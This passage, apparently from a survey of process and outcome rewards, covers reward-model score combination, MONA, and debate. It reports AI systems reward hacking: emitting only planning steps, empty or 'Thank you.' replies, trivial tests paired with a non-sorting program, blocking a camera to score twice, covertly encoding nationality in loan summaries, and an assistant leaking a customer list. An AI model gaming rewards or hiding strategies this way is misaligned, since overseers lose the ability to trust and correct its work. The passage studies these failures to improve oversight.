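Both papers extend their results to people's comparisons of two trajectories, using the standard assumption that people compare sums of rewards. The bounds depend on plan length and coverage in much the same way, but they gain a factor that, in the version by Jia and colleagues, includes e^(2V), where V is the largest possible total reward. This is about 7 if V is 1 and about 485 million if V is 10. If one trajectory is far better than another, people will choose it almost every time, so it is hard to tell from their choices how much better it is.

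### When every step has to succeed

The results change completely for plans that succeed only if every step succeeds. Each step's reward is then 0 or 1, and the outcome is the product of these rewards.

Suppose a lock has 20 switches, each with two positions, and opens only if all of them are set correctly. A learner has records of random attempts and knows only whether each one opened the lock. Each attempt has a 1 in 1,048,576 chance of success. Even in 10,000 attempts, the chance of at least one success is less than 1%, and each failure rules out just one combination.

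Ren and Xie prove that, for at least one of the possible combinations, a learner's expected shortfall is at least

¼ × (1 − n/2^(H−1)).

To be sure of an expected shortfall below 1/8, a learner needs more than 2^(H−2) attempts. That is 262,144 for 20 switches and about 268 million for 30. Other kinds of feedback make the same lock easy:

| Feedback on each random attempt | Attempts needed for 20 switches |
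|---|---|
| Which switches were correct | 1 |
| How many switches were correct | About 20 |
| Whether the lock opened | More than 262,144 |

A learner who is told which switches were wrong needs only one attempt, because those switches can then be flipped. If the learner is told only the total, each attempt gives one equation, since the total is a sum, and 20 random attempts nearly always give enough equations to solve for the 20 positions.

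The random attempts cover every step well, since each switch is correct half the time and so C = 2. The theorem by Jia and colleagues still does not apply, because the outcome is not a sum of rewards for single switches. We could make it such a sum by including the positions of all earlier switches in the description of the situation and giving the whole reward to the last step. But the correct last step, with all earlier switches also correct, would appear only once in 1,048,576 attempts. C would rise from 2 to over a million, so coverage would be poor.

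These numbers apply to a learner whose data come from random attempts. A system that already gets each step right 90% of the time will complete about 12% of 20-step tasks, so outcome labels are much more informative for it. This may partly explain why training on outcomes can work for language models that are already fairly competent.

Labels on single steps are enough to solve the lock because each switch is right or wrong regardless of the others. In the leak, whether a step is wrong depends on the other steps. If a harm arises only when 20 individually harmless steps occur together, outcome labels on random trajectories will almost never reveal it, and labels on single steps judged in isolation won't reveal it at all.

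### Between sums and locks

Many tasks are harder to learn than a sum but easier than a lock. Ren and Xie describe the difficulty of these tasks with two coefficients.

The reward process coefficient, κ, measures how much two candidate sets of step rewards can differ relative to the difference in their outcomes. For each pair of candidates, the average squared difference between their rewards at each step is summed over all steps, then divided by the average squared difference between their outcomes. κ is the largest such ratio for any pair. If two locks require opposite positions for all 20 switches, their step rewards differ by 1 at every step, but their outcomes differ in only 2 of the 1,048,576 possible attempts. The ratio is 20 ÷ (2/1,048,576), or about 10.5 million.

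To value a step, the learner combines its reward with the value of what will follow. This can shrink the difference between a good step and a bad one, and the Bellman inverse coefficient, χ, reflects how much. When the learner adds the two, the difference keeps its full size and χ = 1. When every step has to succeed, the learner multiplies the step's reward by the probability of completing the rest. If that probability is never below v, χ is at most 1/v². With 19 steps to go and a 90% chance of success on each, v is about 13.5% and the limit on χ is about 55. With a 50% chance on each, the limit is about 275 billion.

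The shortfall of their generalized algorithm is then at most of the order of

V²L × (√(κH²C/n) + √(χH⁴/n)),

where V is the largest possible outcome and L limits how sharply the outcome can respond to a single reward. If neither coefficient grows exponentially with H, the amount of data required doesn't either.

This guarantee requires the learner to know the rule that turns step rewards into outcomes and to be able to apply it backward from the last step. The value of the remaining steps must also enter the calculation linearly, with a weight between 0 and 1. Some natural rules fail these conditions. Suppose a ten-step task adds up rewards but ends at the first reward that is not positive. Rewards of 1, 1 and −1 give a total of 1, and so do ten rewards of 0.1, so only feedback on the steps would distinguish the early failure from the slow progress.

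Taking the largest step reward as the outcome also violates the conditions. If the last step always earns the maximum, the outcome gives no information about any earlier step. Ren and Xie do not determine which other rules are learnable.

### Inspections along the way

A compromise is to judge the work at a few points along the way. Emadi (2026), in *The Critical Horizon*, calculates how far back from an outcome a learner can tell a good step from a bad one, and where to place inspections when that is not far enough.

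Suppose a factory part is either good or defective, and each stage of production has a 5% chance of switching it to the other. After 20 stages, a part that started out good has a 56% chance of being good, and one that started out defective has a 44% chance. After 100 stages, the two chances differ by less than 0.003 percentage points, so we can learn almost nothing about the first stage from the final test. Similarly, later steps in reasoning may correct an early mistake, or they may fail in a way that would have happened without it.

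Let Δ² measure how different the results of a good and a bad step are immediately afterward, and let η be the largest share of this difference that survives each stage. In the factory, η = 0.81. After k stages at most η^k × Δ² is left, and a learner needs roughly 1/(η^k × Δ²) outcomes to detect it. With n outcomes, the learner can therefore see back at most about

ln(nΔ²) / ln(1/η)

stages, which Emadi calls the critical horizon. For a million outcomes, Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, it is about 109 stages. If η falls to 0.7, it is 32. Doubling the number of outcomes adds fewer than seven stages when η is 0.9.

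An inspection shortens the distance, because the learner only has to trace a fault from the next inspection and not from the end. The hardest step to judge is the one at the start of the longest stretch without an inspection. If every stage blurs the difference equally, the best design for this worst case is to space inspections evenly. For 100 stages with Δ² = 0.1 and η = 0.9, the formula gives these minimum numbers of trajectories:

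| Inspections before the end | Longest stretch | Trajectories needed for the hardest step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | About 376,000 |
| 1 | 50 | About 1,900 |
| 3 | 25 | About 140 |
| 9 | 10 | About 29 |

In simulations with 20 stages and three inspections, spacing the inspections evenly gave a worst-case error 40–47% lower than placing them early, late or at random. If some stages blur the difference more than others, each inspection should come as late as the available data allow, which puts inspections closer together around the stages that blur it most. To keep the amount of data needed from growing exponentially, the number of inspections must increase almost in proportion to the length of the process.

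Running many continuations from the same point can also help, but it helps less if their outcomes are correlated. With a correlation of 0.2, 500 continuations give only about as much information as five independent ones. This limit does not apply if the system samples each continuation independently from a fixed starting point.

Emadi attributes the apparent conflict between the exponential barrier and Jia and colleagues' result to coverage, which can get exponentially worse as a process gets longer, as it did in the lock. Emadi also studies a different question, whether a learner can tell that a particular step was bad, while Jia and colleagues bound the error in a policy's value. If a bad step hardly affects the outcome, missing it matters little to someone who cares only about outcomes, but more to someone who objects to the step itself. Missing it can also matter later, because early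 defects will show up in the finished parts once the factory fixes its later stages.

An inspection examines what the process has produced so far, so it can find only faults that already exist. Emadi acknowledges that some work can't be judged until it is complete, such as a component that engineers can test only after assembly. Similarly, in the office leak, an inspector who arrived after the second step would find the customer list in private files and the public folder empty. To prevent the leak, she would have to ask what the assistant was going to do next.

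## Combining step scores into a score for the whole solution

To choose among several solutions, or to train a system on them, developers need a combining rule, a function that turns a process reward model's step scores for each solution into one number.

Suppose a coat costs £40, a sale takes 25% off, and a voucher takes off another £5. A language model works out the price in three steps, and a process reward model scores each step between 0 and 1:

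- 25% of £40 is £10 (0.9);
- £40 − £10 = £30 (0.8);
- £30 − £5 = £25 (0.7).

Call this solution A. Solution B has five steps, with scores of 0.95, 0.95, 0.6, 0.95 and 0.95. Solution C spells out every detail in ten steps, each with a score of 0.9. Five simple rules rank the three solutions as follows:

| Rule | A | B | C | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504 | 0.489 | 0.349 | A, B, C |
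| Minimum | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.9 | C, A, B |
| Mean | 2.4 ÷ 3 = 0.8 | 0.88 | 0.9 | C, B, A |
| Last score | 0.7 | 0.95 | 0.9 | B, C, A |
| Sum | 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4 | 4.4 | 9 | C, B, A |

A scores higher than B under the product and the minimum, but lower under the other three rules. C has no weak step, yet it comes last under the product because its ten scores, each slightly below 1, multiply to a low number. The sum is instead biased toward longer solutions, since every extra step with a positive score raises it, even if the step achieves nothing.

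### What a step score means

How step scores should be combined depends on what they measure. *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes correctness scores, which give the chance that a step is correct, from prospect scores, which give the chance of reaching the right answer from that point.

Correctness scores can suitably be combined by taking their product or their minimum. If each score is the chance that a step is correct given that all earlier steps are, the product is the chance that the whole solution is correct. If each score ignores whether the earlier steps are correct, that chance also depends on how the errors are related, as it did for the risks of several convictions. For solution A, the chance that all three steps are correct could then be anywhere from 1 − (0.1 + 0.2 + 0.3) = 0.4 to 0.7. The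 minimum score is the top of this range, and the product is the correct value if the errors are independent.

Another advantage of the product, when the scores are conditional chances of this kind, is that it does not depend on how we divide the solution into steps. If we merge A's first two steps, the chance that the merged step is correct is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and the product is still 0.504. The minimum does depend on the division. It falls from 0.7 to 0.504 if we merge all three steps, so a writer could raise it by cutting the same solution into smaller steps.

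Prospect scores need a different rule. Suppose a problem takes three steps, a system gets each one right 90% of the time, and any mistake ruins the answer. After a correct first step, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. After a correct second step it is 0.9, and after a correct third step it is 1. The solution is certainly right, but the product of these scores is 0.729 and the minimum is 0.81. Both are too low because they include the risk of mistakes that the system didn't make. The last score gives the correct value of 1 because it already takes the earlier steps into account.

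The last score also equals the chance of success before the first step, 0.729, plus the three steps' advantages of 0.081, 0.09 and 0.1.

However, a perfect final prospect score shows only that the answer is right. If someone works out the discount on the coat as £5 and then takes off £10 for the voucher, the two mistakes still give the correct price of £25. The last prospect score is 1, while accurate correctness scores would be low for both mistaken steps. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that using only the last score departs from the original purpose of a process reward model.

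Developers can get correctness labels from people or from a language model that checks each step. They usually estimate prospects from repeated attempts to finish the solution. If six of eight attempts reach the right answer, the estimate is 0.75. Some developers instead label a step correct if at least one of the eight attempts succeeds, which gave the Qwen team its best results with this method. Such a label falls between correctness and prospects. If each attempt has only a 20% chance of success, the step still has an 83% chance of being labeled correct.

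### Which rule selects the best solutions?

Early work did not follow this distinction. Lightman and colleagues, whose labels came from people, multiplied the step scores. The Math-Shepherd paper, which introduced a collection of automatically labeled solutions, used the lowest step score, although its labels estimated the chance of reaching a correct answer from each step.

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues compared three rules on the same scores. A language model wrote eight solutions to each problem in seven sets of mathematics and science questions, and a process reward model selected one of the eight. The table gives the average percentage of selected solutions with the right answer:

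| Reward model | Source of its step labels | Last | Product | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Math-Shepherd | Prospects | 65.4 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | People | 64.7 | 64.9 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B | Prospects, kept only where an AI judge agreed | 66.1 | 67.6 | 67.1 |
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Prospects | 64.1 | 64.2 | 64.5 |
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B | Prospects | 63.1 | 64.9 | 63.5 |

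The first two rows give the clearest comparison, because both reward models started from the same language model and differ in their training data. The results fit the theory: the last score works best for the model trained on prospects and worst for the one trained on human labels. The paper concludes that this pattern holds across several models, but the last two rows are exceptions. The last score also lost its advantage in the first row when a larger model wrote the solutions, with 69.3 for the last score, 69.5 for the product and 69.4 for the minimum.

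Much of this irregularity comes from one of the seven sets, the science and mathematics questions of the multiple-choice test MMLU, on which the last score did badly for almost every reward model. Without that set, the first reward model's averages on the larger model's solutions become 68.4 for the last score, 67.8 for the product and 67.7 for the minimum, as the theory predicts. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B is still an exception, because it does better with the product.

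The rules also differ less in practice than in the coat example. Four of the reward models that the Qwen team examined, including Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B, gave the final step the lowest score in more than 40% of solutions. In those solutions, the minimum and the last score are equal. This would be expected of prospect scores, because the chance of success drops to zero once a solution ends in a wrong answer.

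The quality of the scores seems to matter at least as much as the rule for combining them. Choosing the most common of the eight answers, without a reward model, was right 66.2% of the time. Four of the five reward models in the table did worse than this under every rule.

This test also counts only final answers, so the rule that scores highest may not be the best for judging reasoning. On solutions with right answers but faulty steps, the first reward model in the table located the fault 3.8% of the time on average, and the second 38.2%. Yet with the product rule, the two models select right answers almost equally well.

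Other researchers have found different methods to work best. In *VersaPRM*, Zeng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model for 14 subjects, including law, history and biology. They gave a language model the correct answer and had it look for the first bad step in each training solution, so the labels recorded whether steps were correct. They then compared the minimum, the mean and the last score on about 2,060 questions, with up to 128 solutions to each, and the minimum did best overall. This fits the theory, although they estimated that only about 75% of the training solutions had correct labels.

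Labels of this kind give another reason to avoid using the last step's score for the whole solution. Zeng and colleagues discarded everything after the first bad step, so their reward model was never trained to score a valid deduction from a false premise. If it gives such a deduction a high score, the last score will be high despite the earlier mistake, while the minimum will still be low because it includes the bad step's score.

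*The Bidirectional Process Reward Model* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared four ways of combining step scores. Averaged over all tests, the mean selected a right answer 47.45% of the time, the minimum 47.34%, the product 47.01% and the maximum 45.88%. A lead of 0.11 points is weak evidence that the mean is better. The mean won in five of nine combinations of reward model and solution writer, the minimum in three and the maximum in one. The researchers adopted the minimum anyway, arguing that a single error invalidates a proof. They did not test the last score, which would be the right choice under the theory because the training labels were Math-Shepherd's.

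The maximum uses only the highest step score, so it is surprising that it trailed by less than two points. This may be because scores within a solution rise and fall together. If each score already reflects much of what came before, even a poor rule for combining them will preserve a good deal of information about the whole solution.

Wang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding the Score*, preferred the geometric mean for problems that involve pictures. This is the nth root of the product of n scores. It removes the product's penalty for length but still drops sharply if any score is close to zero. In the coat example it gives 0.80 for A, 0.87 for B and 0.90 for C, so it agrees with the ordinary mean. The table shows how often each rule selected a right answer from eight solutions, for three sizes of the model that wrote them:

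| Rule | 8 billion parameters | 26 billion | 38 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geometric mean | 41.7 | 46.8 | 55.2 |
| How far the solution gets before its first error | 41.3 | 46.3 | 54.7 |
| Share of steps judged correct | 41.0 | 45.8 | 54.3 |
| Bonus for runs of correct steps | 40.7 | 45.4 | 54.0 |
| Mean with more weight on later steps | 39.5 | 44.0 | 52.5 |

The comparison favoured the geometric mean. Wang and colleagues moved a step's score towards neutral when the step relied on a doubtful reading of the picture. The geometric mean uses these adjusted scores, while the three rules in the middle of the table use only whether a step counts as right or wrong. Wang and colleagues did not test the product, the minimum or the last score, so the result does not show that the geometric mean would beat those.

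### What happens when a system trains on the score

A combining rule that selects well from finished solutions can still be a bad target for training, because a system in training can change what it writes to suit the rule. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained language models on scores from a process reward model and found that the usual way of adding rewards made the language models collapse.

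In reinforcement learning, a step's return is the reward credited to it, and training makes steps with high returns more likely. The return is normally the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Cheng and colleagues proposed using the worst score instead. If the steps have scores r₁, …, rₙ and the worst one is step w, the minimum-form return of step t is

G(t) = min(r_t, …, rₙ) if t ≤ w, and 0 if t > w.

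Every step up to the lowest-scoring one gets that lowest score, because those steps led to it. Later steps get nothing, because they cannot change the lowest score.

To avoid rewriting the training program, the researchers multiply each score by a weight and then add as usual:

r*ᵢ = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ/T) / (exp(−r₁/T) + … + exp(−rₙ/T)).

The weights add up to 1, and steps with lower scores get larger weights. As the temperature T approaches zero, the worst step gets all the weight, and the sum of the weighted scores from any step onward becomes the minimum-form return. The experiments used T = 0.1.

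One solution from the training data shows the difference. Its first three steps plan the work and the other six carry it out. Negative scores mark the steps that the reward model classifies as wrong. The last column applies the formula with T = 0.1.

| Step | Score | Sum from here on | Minimum-form return | Approximation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (planning) | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 2 (planning) | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
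| 3 (planning) | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 4 | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 5 | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.70 | −0.66 |
| 6 | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 7 | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.70 | −0.58 |
| 8 | −0.22 | −0.54 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 9 | −0.32 | −0.32 | 0 | −0.01 |

When the step scores are summed, the planning steps have positive returns and every later step has a negative one. Training therefore makes the model more likely to plan and less likely to solve the problem. In one case, the trained model answered a trigonometry problem with seven headed paragraphs about which identities to use and never calculated anything. This is reward hacking, in which a system gets a high score without doing the task. It differs from multi-step reward hacking, where the steps produce a reward only in combination, because each planning step is rewarded on its own.

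The minimum-form return removes this incentive, because adding good steps can never raise the minimum. But it penalizes the sound planning steps in the example as much as the worst mistake, and doesn't penalize the errors in steps 8 and 9 at all. Training partly corrects for this by comparing each solution with others to the same problem, so planning steps are also rewarded when they lead to solutions without serious errors.

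Cheng and colleagues trained three models on about 8,000 mathematics problems. Their reward model had learned from the human labels that Lightman and colleagues collected. They compared training on its scores alone, on an automatic check of the final answer alone, and on both, with the answer check available for only a tenth of the problems. With the sum, the runs collapsed at training step 25, even when the answer check was included. By step 80 the model averaged about 30% on five mathematics tests, below the 39.5% it had scored before training. With the minimum, training remained stable for more than 200 steps. The best saved version of each model had these averages:

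| Model | Before training | Step scores only | Answer check only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6 | 45.6 | 43.8 | 47.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5 | 49.3 | 48.3 | 53.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5 | 40.3 | 40.6 | 43.3 |

On one of the tests, training with step scores also reached the same accuracy as training with the answer check alone in about 30% as many training steps. The highest figure in the table depends on a single contest, where the version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on both signals scored 82.5% and the other two versions scored 60%. Without that contest, all three versions average between 45% and 46%.

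These experiments are strong evidence against adding step scores when good steps earn positive scores, but weaker evidence against adding in general. If a correct step earned 0 and a mistake earned −1, a system would gain nothing from extra planning. The logarithm of a product works the same way because it is a sum of terms that are never above zero. Cheng and colleagues did not test either alternative.

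### Failures that remained

Using the lowest step score as the score for the whole solution delayed reward hacking but did not prevent it. When Cheng and colleagues trained on step scores alone, the scores kept rising after training step 270 while the share of right answers fell sharply. The model had begun to reply "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or to write nothing at all. The reward model scores each step without seeing what comes after it, so the scores did not reflect the missing solution. A polite remark contains no mistake, so even its lowest step score was high. The same failure appeared in every run that relied only on step scores. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems made the failure much less severe, since an empty reply earns nothing from an answer check.

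Another failure came from how the researchers compared solutions. In one version, they subtracted the average step score of the other solutions from each step's score. If that average is 0.1, a ten-step solution loses 1 point and a one-step solution loses only 0.1. The model learned to leave out the blank lines that separated steps, so that its whole solution counted as one step. Applying the subtraction to each word fragment instead of each step removed this incentive.

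Training on both signals could also break down. In a run that gave the step scores double weight, Qwen2.5-7B began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer check marked as correct. These solutions first appeared at training step 361, and accuracy had collapsed by step 365. The researchers tried marking repetitive solutions as wrong, but this helped little because the model began repeating itself in different words, which their repetition detector missed. The reward model also missed the repetition because its training data contained nothing like it.

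### Are these judgments compositional?

The same rule combines the step scores for every solution, and it uses only those scores and their order. In that sense, the score for the whole solution is compositional. But each step is judged in context. Zhang, Gao and colleagues write the standard step score as a function of the problem, the step itself and all earlier steps. We therefore can't conclude from this whether judging each step in isolation would be enough.

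In the office leak, a process reward model that detects the danger might score the first two steps at 0.99 each and saving the reports at 0.02, so the plan fails if its score is the lowest step score. If the assistant makes a different folder public, all three steps score 0.99 and the plan passes. The last step's score depends on its context, so a developer can't score each step once and reuse the scores in other plans.

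Experiments suggest that this context helps. When Wang and colleagues varied how many earlier steps their reward model could see, it judged steps more accurately with every increase, although the gains shrank quickly beyond four steps. A model would need to see further back than that to catch a leak that depended on something the assistant did twenty steps earlier.

Earlier steps may not be enough either, because the evidence against a step sometimes comes later. Zhang, Gao and colleagues give an example about the sequence 1, 3, 7, 15, in which each number is twice the one before plus 1. The solution contains a guess that the nth number is 2n − 1, followed by a faulty proof. An ordinary reward model gave all five steps at least 0.99, so the solution would have scored high by the product, the minimum, the mean or the last score. A second model, which saw the later steps instead of the earlier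 ones, gave the guess 0.29 and the faulty proof 0.00. But the example does not quite show that later steps were necessary. The guess gives 5 for the third number, and the solution's first step had already calculated 7, so a more careful judge could have rejected the guess at once.

One proposed reward model gives each step a forward score, based on the steps before it, and a backward score, based on the steps after it, then takes a weighted average of the two. With one of the language models tested, it selected right answers 51.3% of the time, compared with 47.4% for the ordinary version. It also located errors more accurately. It outperformed the average of two ordinary reward models, so the benefit did not come only from doubling the computation. However, the backward score can miss a mistake when the later steps are consistent with it. In a geometry solution that dropped a factor of 2,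 the mistaken step had a backward score of 0.63 and a forward score of 0.01.

When a step's score depends on everything before and after it, each score is already a judgment of the whole solution, focused on one step. A reviewer therefore needs the complete solution before she can give any score, and combining the scores no longer means combining separate judgments of the parts.

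## Plans and arguments whose every step passes inspection

An AI system can earn a good score on every step of a task and still do the task badly, even if each score accurately measures what it is meant to measure. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, distinguish two kinds of reward hacking:

- Single-step reward hacking: a system takes an undesired action and gets a high reward for it. For example, a chatbot flatters a user, who then rates the answer highly.
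- Multi-step reward hacking: a system follows an undesired strategy over several steps and gets a high total reward. At least two of the steps are jointly necessary for that total but individually insufficient.

Rating single answers more carefully could stop the flattery, but it may not stop a multi-step hack, because each step may be fine on its own. The office leak works the same way, except that the steps together produce harm instead of reward.

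### Easy tests for a bad program

In one of their experiments, a language model solves small programming problems in two steps. It first writes ten tests, each with an input and the correct output, and then writes a program that should pass them. A second language model scores the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for covering the whole problem. This score has a tenth of the weight of the program's score, which is the share of the tests it passes, minus 0.002 for every character of code. The researchers trained the model on 649 problems and kept 500 for evaluation. They used better tests of their own only to measure how good the programs really were.

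After about 500 rounds of ordinary reinforcement learning, the model had found a shortcut. When asked for a program that sorts a list, it wrote the same test ten times, checking that the list 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 came out unchanged. The test is correct, but the program passed it by returning whatever list it received, without sorting anything.

This fits the definition of a multi-step hack. The empty program would fail if the tests included an unsorted list. A program that sorts would also pass the easy tests, but its eight extra characters would lower its score by 0.016 points. So the highest total requires both the easy tests and the empty program.

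The model's tests had begun to change before its programs did. After 300 to 400 rounds, it was still writing mostly sensible programs. But when a problem asked it to capitalize the first and last letter of each word, its tests contained only single words or no text. A model trained with the researchers' alternative method also tested whole sentences and single letters.

Anyone who read the tests and the program together would notice this trick. Farquhar and colleagues chose simple tasks so that they could see the hacking. They worry more about future systems whose strategies no overseer understands, because an overseer who cannot recognize a bad strategy cannot penalize it.

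The experiment was also somewhat artificial. The language model could already solve most such problems, so the researchers told it to act as a "bad programmer" to leave room for improvement. They believe this instruction subtly affected what it learned.

### Blocking the camera

A second experiment involves more steps. An agent moves around a 4 × 4 grid with two boxes and a hole in one corner. The designers want it to push one box into the hole. The agent earns 1 point for each box that goes in and loses 0.01 for every move. A camera pointed at the hole ends the task when it detects a box going in.

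The agent can get around this by pushing one box in front of the camera, pushing the other into the hole unseen, and then pushing in the first. A task lasts at most 50 moves, so the extra moves always subtract less than half a point, while the second box adds a whole point. The designers themselves score the second box as −1, but the agent never sees that score.

Pushing a box across the grid is an ordinary move in this task. Whether a particular push is part of a hack depends on where the camera is and what the agent does next.

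### Rewarding each step without its consequences

In situation sᵢ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aᵢ with the largest value of

r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + the expected sum of all later rewards.

Farquhar and colleagues propose to replace the second term with a forecast. Their method is called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It favours the action with the largest value of

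rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ).

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, an estimate of how much the action will help later. The overseer has to make this estimate without seeing what the action leads to.

In the programming task, suppose varied tests and easy tests both get full marks, worth 0.1. Varied tests lead to a program that scores 0.6, and easy tests lead to one that scores 0.9. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the varied tests with 0.7 and the easy ones with 1.0, so the model learns to write easy tests. MONA credits both with 0.1, so training favors neither easier tests nor more varied ones.

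The researchers gave both methods the same step rewards and ran each ten times. The models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got higher rewards, but those trained with MONA wrote programs that did better on the separate tests. For the sorting problem, the MONA model wrote a program that sorts.

Farquhar and colleagues also prove a theorem about incentives. They draw a diagram with an arrow from each thing to whatever it directly affects. An agent has an incentive to control something if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward that the training takes into account. If T is the last step, the theorem lists what an agent has an incentive to control when it chooses aᵢ:

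- with ordinary reinforcement learning, sᵢ, …, s_T and rᵢ, …, r_T;
- with MONA, only sᵢ, rᵢᴵ and rᵢᴬ.

In the diagram, sᵢ is the situation that the action affects directly. A MONA agent gains nothing by preparing a hack for later, because later rewards do not count when it chooses the current action. But it still has an incentive to make the overseer think well of that action.

The theorem does not rule out all multi-step hacks by the agent. The overseer would approve the first step of a hack if that step also looked useful for a legitimate reason. A model might also have acquired its own goals during training and plan for them without being rewarded for it.

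In the camera task, MONA kept agents from discovering the hack and also removed it from an agent that had already learned it. The researchers started with an agent that always blocked the camera and used MONA to train it to push in a single box. This took about as long as training a new agent.

### How good does the forecast have to be?

In the camera task, the researchers calculated the best way to act by the designers' own standard and approved each action according to how well an agent could do after taking it. Real overseers rarely have such a forecast. Even with this approval, agents that also optimized over many future moves became more likely to block the camera.

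Adding random errors to the approval made the agents that looked only one step ahead less reliable. Letting them look a few steps further could restore good performance without hacking. How far they could safely look depended on the hack. In a version where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, agents could look further ahead before they learned to block it. A designer who does not know the hack cannot calculate this limit in advance.

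Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the original training data and then replaced the ideal approval with predictions from small statistical models. The models had been trained on example trajectories to estimate the chances of intended behaviour and of hacking.

| Training method | Scored twice by blocking the camera | Scored once, as intended |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 91.5% | 7.7% |
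| MONA with ideal approval | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval (best run) | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm the original result using data that Farquhar and colleagues released, not independent training runs. The third row is hard to interpret because Heath trained that agent for 1,536 steps, compared with about a million for the others. It usually failed to get even one box into the hole, so it had little opportunity to hack by putting in a second. It remains unclear whether MONA with learned approval would prevent hacking in a competent agent.

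### What MONA gives up

An agent trained with MONA can miss a good plan if the overseer does not see why its first step is good. In the earlier example of the two software libraries, suppose the overseer would choose the powerful one and use either one badly. If the overseer approves each library according to what the overseer would get from using it, the agent chooses the simple one. The agent then uses it well, because that earns a higher immediate reward, and ends up with 2/3.

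The agent does better than the overseer, whose own plan is worth 0, but it misses the best plan, using the powerful library well, which is worth 1. Farquhar and colleagues prove more generally that a perfectly optimized MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval is the value that the expert could achieve after the action, and that the agent finds an optimal plan if the approval is the value of the best possible continuation. In the example, an overseer who recognized that the agent would use either library well would approve the powerful one.

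Their own example of what MONA might lose is a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Move 37 of the second game looked like a mistake to top players, who understood only after the game how good it was. An overseer would probably not have approved it. Rejecting such a move would be a pure loss in Go, because the rules define winning exactly. But where the reward is unreliable, an overseer who can't understand a strategy also can't tell whether it is brilliant or a hack. Farquhar and colleagues intended MONA for much more capable systems, and did not recommend it for those of 2025, whose hacks they thought developers could still detect and correct.

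MONA also doesn't discourage single-step hacks. In the programming task, the model sometimes wrote a program that recognized each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The penalty for long programs, not MONA, made this a poor strategy.

How much MONA can prevent therefore depends on how developers divide the task into steps. If they treated the tests and the program as one step with one reward, the trick with the sorted list would become a single-step hack. Farquhar and colleagues advise making each step no larger than an overseer can judge accurately. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah argue that single steps should be easier to deal with because a single action offers fewer ways to tamper with the evaluation and can do less damage. A long plan can also lead to situations that nobody has experience of judging.

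### Why feedback from outcomes brings the problem back

The overseer could try to improve the forecast by checking outcomes, but this can restore the incentive that MONA removes. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a third task, in which a language model summarizes a loan application and then accepts or rejects it from the summary alone. In the invented data, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's income and expenses predicted it 70% of the time. The researchers did not want the model to use nationality, so they penalized summaries that mentioned it.

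A correct decision earned 1 point and a wrong one lost 1 point. A model that used only income and expenses could therefore average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while a model that used nationality could reach 1. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored well above 0.4, although the summaries almost never mentioned nationality. It had learned to describe the same finances more negatively if the applicant was English, because rejecting English applicants was correct in the data. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the model's decisions became much less accurate. With MONA, the model scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference.

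The researchers then kept the one-step training but changed how they approved each summary. They gave it to a separate copy of the language model, which they did not train further, and approved it if that copy made the correct decision. The model in training once again learned to convey nationality through the tone of its summaries. It could influence the copy's decision this way, so it no longer had to coordinate with its own later step.

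This is a reason for caution about prospect scores, which rate a step by the chance of success from there, because they also reward a step for setting up a successful hack. Farquhar and colleagues exclude them from MONA. They list six ways to form the approval, roughly from the safest to the least safe:

| Basis for approving an action | Main drawback |
|---|---|
| Whether it would help the overseer finish the task | Excludes plans that the overseer could not carry out |
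| How useful the overseer expects it to be if the AI continues | Excludes plans that the overseer cannot follow |
| A forecast by someone better informed, such as a prediction market | The forecasters may predict a high reward without revealing that it comes from a hack |
| The result when the overseer finishes the task in a simulation | The action may steer the overseer into completing a hack |
| The result when the AI finishes the task in a simulation | Rewards any hack that works in the simulation |
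| The actual result | The same as ordinary reinforcement learning |

They expect the second option to be right in many cases. It relies on the overseer's own understanding but does not require the overseer to think of the plan.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Overseers may need help to understand a difficult step. One proposal is debate, in which two AI systems defend opposing answers to a question and a human judge decides between them. The debaters can point the judge to the disputed part of the argument, so the judge does not have to read everything. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that debaters need to be selective because, even if an AI system can work out an answer briefly, the version a person could check may be far too long to write down.

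Barnes and Christiano (2020), in *Debate update*, tested debate with human debaters and judges, mostly on physics questions. One early problem was that a dishonest debater could make a series of correct claims that were misleading together. The honest debater had to pick one claim to dispute, and none of them was false. Barnes and Christiano solved this by letting the debaters also dispute whether the claims, taken together, supported the answer.

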